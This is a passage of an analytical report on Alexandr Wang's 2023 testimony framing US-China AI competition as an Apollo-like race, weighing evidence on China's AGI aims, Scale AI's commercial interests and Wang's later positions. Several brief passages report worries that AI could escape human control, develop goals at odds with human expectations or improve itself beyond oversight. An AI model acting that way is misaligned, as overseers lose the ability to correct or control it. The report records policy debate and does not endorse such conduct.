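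Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, took the opposite view in The Wire China in 2025. They argued that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, that the top leaders had not made it a national target, and that there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. They saw economic development as the real aim, with AI Plus as the main example. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) similarly describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and robotics, but names DeepSeek's Liang and Alibaba's chief executive as exceptions who talk about AGI.

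Both sides can cite the 2026 five-year plan, which encourages researchers to "explore" paths towards *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or simply general-purpose AI. Johanna Costigan, a co-editor of the DigiChina forum, prefers the broader translation and points out that the government's annual work report for 2026 omits the term. Qian thinks the plan means AGI, because the same passage deals with general-purpose models separately. Qian's reading seems more convincing, but "explore" is a weak verb in a plan full of instructions to accelerate. Qian also calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", and says the push for AGI comes from scientists and companies rather than from the leadership.

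Spreading AI and pursuing AGI are compatible aims. Researchers at CSET argue that China is spreading AI faster than the United States while also sponsoring several routes to AGI, including brain-inspired systems and robots that learn from the physical world. Liang repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he was still pursuing AGI (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). Official language may also be a poor guide to what laboratories are doing. Qian notes that MiniMax, which has a reputation for purely commercial aims, reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. American companies would call that a step towards AI that improves itself.

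On balance, the evidence suggests that Beijing mainly wants useful AI throughout the economy and supports AGI research as one of several long-term bets. If Beijing were running an Apollo programme for AGI, it would probably have included the programme in its annual work report.

### Computer vision as a case study

Wang's best example of Chinese state power was computer vision. He said government money for facial recognition had helped China overtake the field's American inventors. He called this a case study in the Chinese system's ability to deploy AI, according to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript.

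The state's role as a customer makes this argument plausible. A police force that buys facial recognition gives the supplier revenue, a demanding practical problem and possibly access to many images. This part of China's record most resembles Apollo, because the US government also helped the young chip industry by buying its products. But the 2017 national AI plan cannot explain China's lead in visual recognition, because the State Council already described China as leading the world in that field in the plan itself. Demand from many police forces and local governments is also quite different from Apollo, in which one agency pursued one design.

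Wang's benchmark evidence was much weaker than the case study. The COCO test measures whether a model can find and outline common things such as people, dogs, cars and chairs, though Wang presented it in December as a contest on aerial images. The page he cited was a running table of published results rather than the outcome of one contest. Its order could change whenever researchers published a better score, which may be why Brennan had given slightly different placings in September.

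Four of the top five places show that Chinese companies and universities were doing excellent research on object detection, and some of those methods would be useful in drones and cars. But the table can't show who was best at recognising faces or analysing aerial images, because COCO tests neither. It also leaves out systems that companies or armed forces keep secret, and it doesn't measure whether the PLA could use the technology in combat.

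### How did Wang's censorship forecast turn out?

In July 2023, Wang expected censorship to make China more reluctant to invest in language models. That September, other experts told the Senate intelligence committee that censorship put Chinese developers at a disadvantage, the South China Morning Post reported in *China’s adoption of AI isn’t as great as Washington fears*.

The forecast was wrong about investment and mostly wrong about results. Brookings reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and that Alibaba's Qwen models have replaced Meta's Llama as the most popular open family. DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, probably with far less computing power. Some of this performance may come from distillation, the training of a model on the outputs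 of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its models on a large scale. But Brookings judges that distillation is only part of the explanation, since the Chinese laboratories have also published real technical advances.

Wang was right that censorship would continue. Regulators still concentrate on keeping politically sensitive material out of models' output, and developers find the rules burdensome, according to Graylin and colleagues. But Wang wrongly assumed that Beijing would have to choose between control and capability. A model that avoids questions about Chinese politics can still write software or answer customers, and most of its commercial value comes from such tasks. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, wrote in the DigiChina forum that China has regulated generative AI permissively, as it once regulated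 its internet companies.

Chips have held Chinese companies back more than censorship has. Engineers at the 2026 conference described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the leading international ones, and the most advanced Chinese models still depend largely on foreign hardware that companies access through partners abroad. Wang predicted in 2023 that Beijing would suppress the technology, but in July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models.

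### Apollo, Sputnik and the Manhattan Project

Kennedy chose the Moon because the United States was behind the Soviet Union in space. Wang's comparison therefore puts China in the position of the United States in 1961, and the United States in that of the Soviet Union, which led early and lost. This fits Wang's view that America was ahead in language models but could be overtaken. The comparison also makes China's success sound more certain than it was, because Apollo succeeded. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of the German research institute MERICS is more cautious about the 2026 plan, warning that Beijing's enthusiasm does not guarantee success.

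Other people have compared AI with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in October 1957. Within a year, the US government had created NASA and passed a law to fund science education. In his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee described the victories of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program over champion Go players as China's Sputnik moment. AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie two months before the State Council issued its AI plan. In January 2025, the American investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 model a Sputnik moment, this time for the United States. People use the Sputnik comparison to urge a country to respond and invest, but it doesn't specify what the government should build.

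The Manhattan Project was the US Army's secret wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. AFCEA, a military communications association, opened its report on Wang's hearing, *AI: China's Strengths and Weaknesses*, with the idea that America faced a "Manhattan Project moment". In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to reach AGI first. The government would have to bring researchers and computing power under its own control, and probably keep their work secret. That would be a much bigger break with current practice than anything Wang proposed in 2023, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper that argued against such a programme.

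An Apollo-style response would be public, with one civilian goal, a deadline and a budget to match. NASA's budget peaked at 4.4 per cent of federal spending, which would have been roughly $270 billion of the $6.1 trillion or so that the US government spent in 2023. Wang proposed far less. The sums he asked Congress to prioritise that December came to about $1.6 billion. He said Congress was discussing $30 billion a year for AI across the whole government, but even that would have been about half a per cent of federal spending.

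## Did the comparison exaggerate the race, and did it serve Scale AI?

The comparison exaggerated the race in some respects, since Wang's spending figures overstated the Chinese effort. It also served Scale, because each of his five requests to Congress matched something Scale sold or was trying to sell. Neither criticism proves the other. China's progress was real, and in language models it went further than Wang expected in 2023.

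### How race framing can create a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at the University of Cambridge, set out the main worry five years before Wang testified. Their paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), considered the risks of talking about a race as well as the risks of running one. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict would become more likely. If American officials believe that China is racing, they will probably speed up. Chinese officials will see this and speed up too, so the belief can become true even if it was false at the start. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including China's ambitious national goals.

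By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was more critical. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his fuller argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies. This criticism applies only partly to Wang's 2023 testimony, which was about military AI rather than AGI.

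Race framing can also weaken the case for caution. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), companies such as OpenAI have opposed particular regulations, including rules on copyrighted material, by saying the regulations would hurt America's chances against China. The AI Now Institute makes a related complaint in *The AGI Mythology*, whose subtitle calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments". The record of Wang's hearing includes investor Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which argued against safety regulation and called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

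Wang did not go that far. He asked for more testing, and Gallagher opened the hearing by raising the possibility of machines escaping human control. But Gizmodo's *DoD Partners Call for Central Database for Training Military AI* noted that nobody at the hearing seriously discussed whether the armed forces should keep investing in AI weapons.

### The missile gap

The best-known precedent for an exaggerated race is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of how many long-range missiles it was building, so they estimated how many it could build. In 1958 they thought it could have about 500 within a few years. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped lower the estimate to between 10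 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States already had.

The American build-up continued anyway, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. That year the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, admitted that the country had built more than it needed because it had planned for a Soviet force that never appeared. He added that the Soviet build-up then under way was partly a reaction to the American one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that an AI race could become self-fulfilling in the same way.

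A supplier contributed to fears of a missile gap too. Senator Stuart Symington, who was among the most vocal in warning of the gap, took some of his figures from Thomas Lanphier, a former aide. Lanphier had become an executive at Convair, which built Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile. Still, his figures were wrong because the Soviet Union had not built the missiles, and government analysts with nothing to sell had made similar mistakes.

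The missile gap precedent fits Wang's spending claims better than it fits Chinese AI as a whole. The claim that China's government was outspending Washington three to one proved exaggerated when checked, as did estimates of the Soviet missile force. Chinese models did not prove weaker than claimed, and outsiders can test many of them directly because they are free to download.

### The case for urgency

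Gallagher's warning about an exported surveillance state did not depend on China being ahead, because even a moderate chance of a Chinese lead would be worth preventing. Kitchen thought the United States could pull ahead if it acted quickly, and that economic growth from AI could help pay for armed forces he considered underfunded.

*Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, 2026 testimony from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, treated the race as urgent while describing an American lead. It opposed selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China and cited an estimate that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. It also quoted Lin Junyang, a leading scientist at Alibaba, who put the chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years at 20 per cent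 at most.

This is a stronger argument than Wang's. It relies partly on Chinese researchers who had little reason to play down their own prospects, and its aim is for Congress to protect a specific advantage. But the testimony still calls the contest an arms race, so critics can still object that the policy could provoke the effort it is meant to defeat. According to its author, Beijing had set aside nearly $70 billion for semiconductors in December 2025, and American export controls are one reason China wants its own chips.

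### What would a real race look like?

In 1961 analysts could count launchers, but AI has no single equivalent measure. Still, if the race is real, each side should change its plans in response to the other and make sacrifices or take risks to get ahead. The main claims should also hold up to checks by people with no stake in them.

There is growing evidence of the first of these among companies. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic on AI that improves itself. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, found leaders of Chinese laboratories discussing the idea openly. One laboratory, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

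The evidence about governments is more mixed. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Trump met Xi three days later and said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". This suggests that neither government is determined to win at any cost, though the article did not call for slowing down and neither side has published much detail about the guardrails.

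The competition between American and Chinese laboratories was therefore real by 2026, but that does not prove Wang right about everything he told Congress in 2023, when his main evidence was about government money.

### What Scale stood to gain

Wang's five requests lined up with Scale's business as follows:

| Request | Related Scale business |
|---|---|
| Investment | Contracts with the CDAO, the Army and the Air Force |
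| Data supremacy | Labelling and preparing data, its main business |
| Test and evaluation | A platform for testing language models at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, and later an evaluation framework for the CDAO |
| Pathfinder projects | Data for the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle, the Donovan chatbot and, later, the Thunderforge planning system |
| Workforce training | An AI centre in St. Louis that employed labellers and engineers |

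Wang's requests matched Scale's business most closely on data and testing. In December 2023 he asked for about $1.6 billion, including $600 million for those two purposes. Scale would have had to compete for the money, but it was well placed to win some of it. An increase in general AI spending would also have helped many other companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which were all seeking Pentagon contracts.

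Scale's best-known defence deal dates from January 2022, when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a forerunner of the CDAO, signed an agreement worth up to $249 million. Press reports often treated the whole sum as Scale's, but Semafor wrote that Scale was to provide services "as part of" the contract and that its share was unclear. Forbes estimated in 2023 that Scale had received about $60 million in government contracts. Government work was a small business for a company that investors had valued at over $7 billion, but it had room to grow. Scale had cut a fifth of its staff in January 2023, which Wang blamed on a "painful market correction" among its clients.

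Donovan, a chatbot that summarises intelligence and suggests options to commanders, followed in May 2023. Scale deployed it on a classified network for the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. China featured in the sales material as well as in the testimony. Stars and Stripes described a demonstration in which Donovan identified a suspicious Chinese vessel near Taiwan and offered an officer ways to investigate it.

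Scale later got more government work. In *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Wang described Thunderforge, which uses AI agents in military planning. The US AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing body, had also chosen Scale in February 2025 as its first outside evaluator.

### Friends in Washington

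Scale spent over $1 million on federal lobbying in 2022, and Wang had unusually good access to Congress. Semafor reported that Wang had twice briefed the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which Gallagher also chaired. At Scale's own summit in June 2023, Gallagher said that he and Wang were "not like fake D.C. friends, like real friends". A month later, Gallagher presided over Wang's testimony. He introduced Wang with a joke about successful MIT dropouts and did not mention the friendship.

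Michael Kratsios was US chief technology officer in Trump's first administration and acting head of research and engineering at the Pentagon before he became Scale's managing director. Kratsios (2023), in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, asked a House science hearing for AI rules based on testing and evaluation, and pointed out that Scale had built the DEF CON platform. In March 2025 the Senate confirmed him as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Scale then had a former colleague in a senior position, but that alone is no evidence that he steered work to the company, and the AI Safety Institute had chosen Scale a month before his confirmation.

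### Criticism of Wang and criticism of the industry

Much of the criticism is about technology companies in general. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an argument that many prominent promoters of the race stand to benefit through investments and looser regulation. Lucy Suchman, a retired Lancaster University professor, described arms races in general as "self-perpetuating and self-intensifying" in a Washington Post article republished by Stars and Stripes. Neither criticism is evidence about Wang's motives.

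In its report on the hearing, TIME said that Wang cast AI as a patriotic battle between democratic values and an authoritarian regime, and that this pitch had made him a popular government partner. Transformer's account of how Silicon Valley sold the race to Washington opens with a letter from Wang to Trump and places him among several technology leaders who had made the same case for years.

Wang has some good replies. He didn't hide Scale's interest. His opening statement, in the House Armed Services Committee's transcript, named the company's military customers and described three pieces of its government work, but gave no dollar amounts. He also told The Washington Post that Scale did not need military money to succeed. The Forbes estimate makes that plausible, but Scale could still have wanted the business. When it announced its St. Louis office, it called the move "a strategic business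 opportunity" to do mapping and imagery work for the government.

Wang's consistency is a weaker defence. He published his essay on the "AI War" months before the hearing, but Scale had worked with the Pentagon since 2019, so his public warnings do not clearly predate his commercial interest. A stronger defence is that Scale did defence work despite resistance. Wang told CSIS that investors and employees had been sceptical, and that some employees left over it. This was soon after Google dropped Project Maven under pressure from its own staff. A chief executive with purely commercial motives might have stayed away from the Pentagon.

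Wang could still be right despite his commercial interest. Scale AI labels data for the Pentagon, so it is well placed to know how much data the Pentagon wastes. His interest is a reason to check his claims, and some of them, such as the figure of $14.75 billion for Chinese government spending, did not hold up when checked.

### What became of the five requests?

The Pentagon and Congress have since acted on parts of all five requests. The Pentagon's budgets for AI and autonomy have grown a good deal. In August 2023, six weeks after the hearing, it announced the Replicator programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. In January 2026 a new Pentagon AI strategy named seven "pace-setting projects", which are close to what Wang meant by pathfinders. Congress ordered a common framework for assessing AI models in the 2026 defence authorisation act. The Pentagon also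 gave about three million staff access to commercial chatbots in December 2025 through its GenAI.mil service, and offered training with it.

The order of events does not show that Wang's testimony caused what followed. The CDAO had its legal mandate for a central data repository before he endorsed it, and a programme as large as Replicator is unlikely to have resulted from a hearing held six weeks earlier. ChatGPT and the war in Ukraine had already given officials other reasons to act.

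Wang (2025) testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in April 2025 that no federal agency had "truly made progress implementing AI in any meaningful way". The Pentagon was still working towards its data repository. Wang now wanted a National AI Data Reserve for the whole government, and he wanted every agency to start a flagship programme using AI agents within a year. Scale sold both data preparation and agents, so the new requests suited its business as well as the old ones had.

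### Apollo as a model for American programmes

American officials now use the Apollo comparison for their own work. In November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and federal scientific data with AI models to speed up research. The order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Kratsios, by then Trump's science adviser, called it the largest mobilisation of federal scientific resources since Apollo.

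Genesis is closer to Apollo than China's effort is in that a single civilian department runs it. But its main aim, to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, is much vaguer than a Moon landing. Its use of federal data resembles the data reserve Wang had proposed seven months earlier, though the laboratories had been building scientific datasets and supercomputers for decades.

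### Wang after 2023

Wang's language became more warlike and later more cautious. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Scale ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post in which Wang told him that America must win the "AI war".

Six weeks later Wang, Eric Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argued against a Manhattan Project for AI. They reasoned that the United States could not hide a crash programme to build superintelligence, and that China would see an American monopoly on it as a threat to its survival. China might then sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even attack data centres. They called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They still wanted the United States to compete, for example by making more AI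 chips at home.

The paper accepts much of the case against race framing, since it treats China's reaction as a reason for restraint. But Wang kept using the frame, calling AI a "neck-and-neck race" in his April testimony. He said China led on data, the United States led on computing power, and the two were level on algorithms. In 2023 he had told Congress that America could have an almost insurmountable advantage in military data. The two claims don't strictly conflict, but both led him to ask for more spending on the kind of work Scale did.

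He also made a familiar kind of error when he said the PLA had issued 81 contracts to language-model companies in the first half of 2024. The article he cited was about AI adoption across China's public sector, so the total probably includes contracts from civilian bodies.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale, and Wang left to become Meta's first chief AI officer and head of its Superintelligence Labs. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, traced the move to a phone call with Mark Zuckerberg that April, after which Wang sent him a long memo on how to rebuild Meta's AI team. In October 2026 the lab released Muse Wonder, the first of its models that Meta calls frontier-class. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI. That is more than 80 times what Wang asked Congress for in December 2023.

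His best-known public statement of 2026 is about losing control of AI. On 22 November, after Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's Claude model, Wang posted an essay titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". Lichtenberg's *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026) reports that he wrote that models would clearly be able to automate all AI research, and that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits. He rejected any "handover" of society to AI and criticised colleagues who treated superintelligence as inevitable. The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026) adds that he urged companies to prioritise safety and security alongside technical progress. Neither article mentions China.

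This differs sharply from what Wang told Khanna in July 2023, that AGI was ill-defined and should not affect military planning. His new position also suits his employer, Meta, whose business is serving customers. As an example of responsible leadership, he cited Zuckerberg's call for most computing power to go to serving customers rather than to AI that improves itself.
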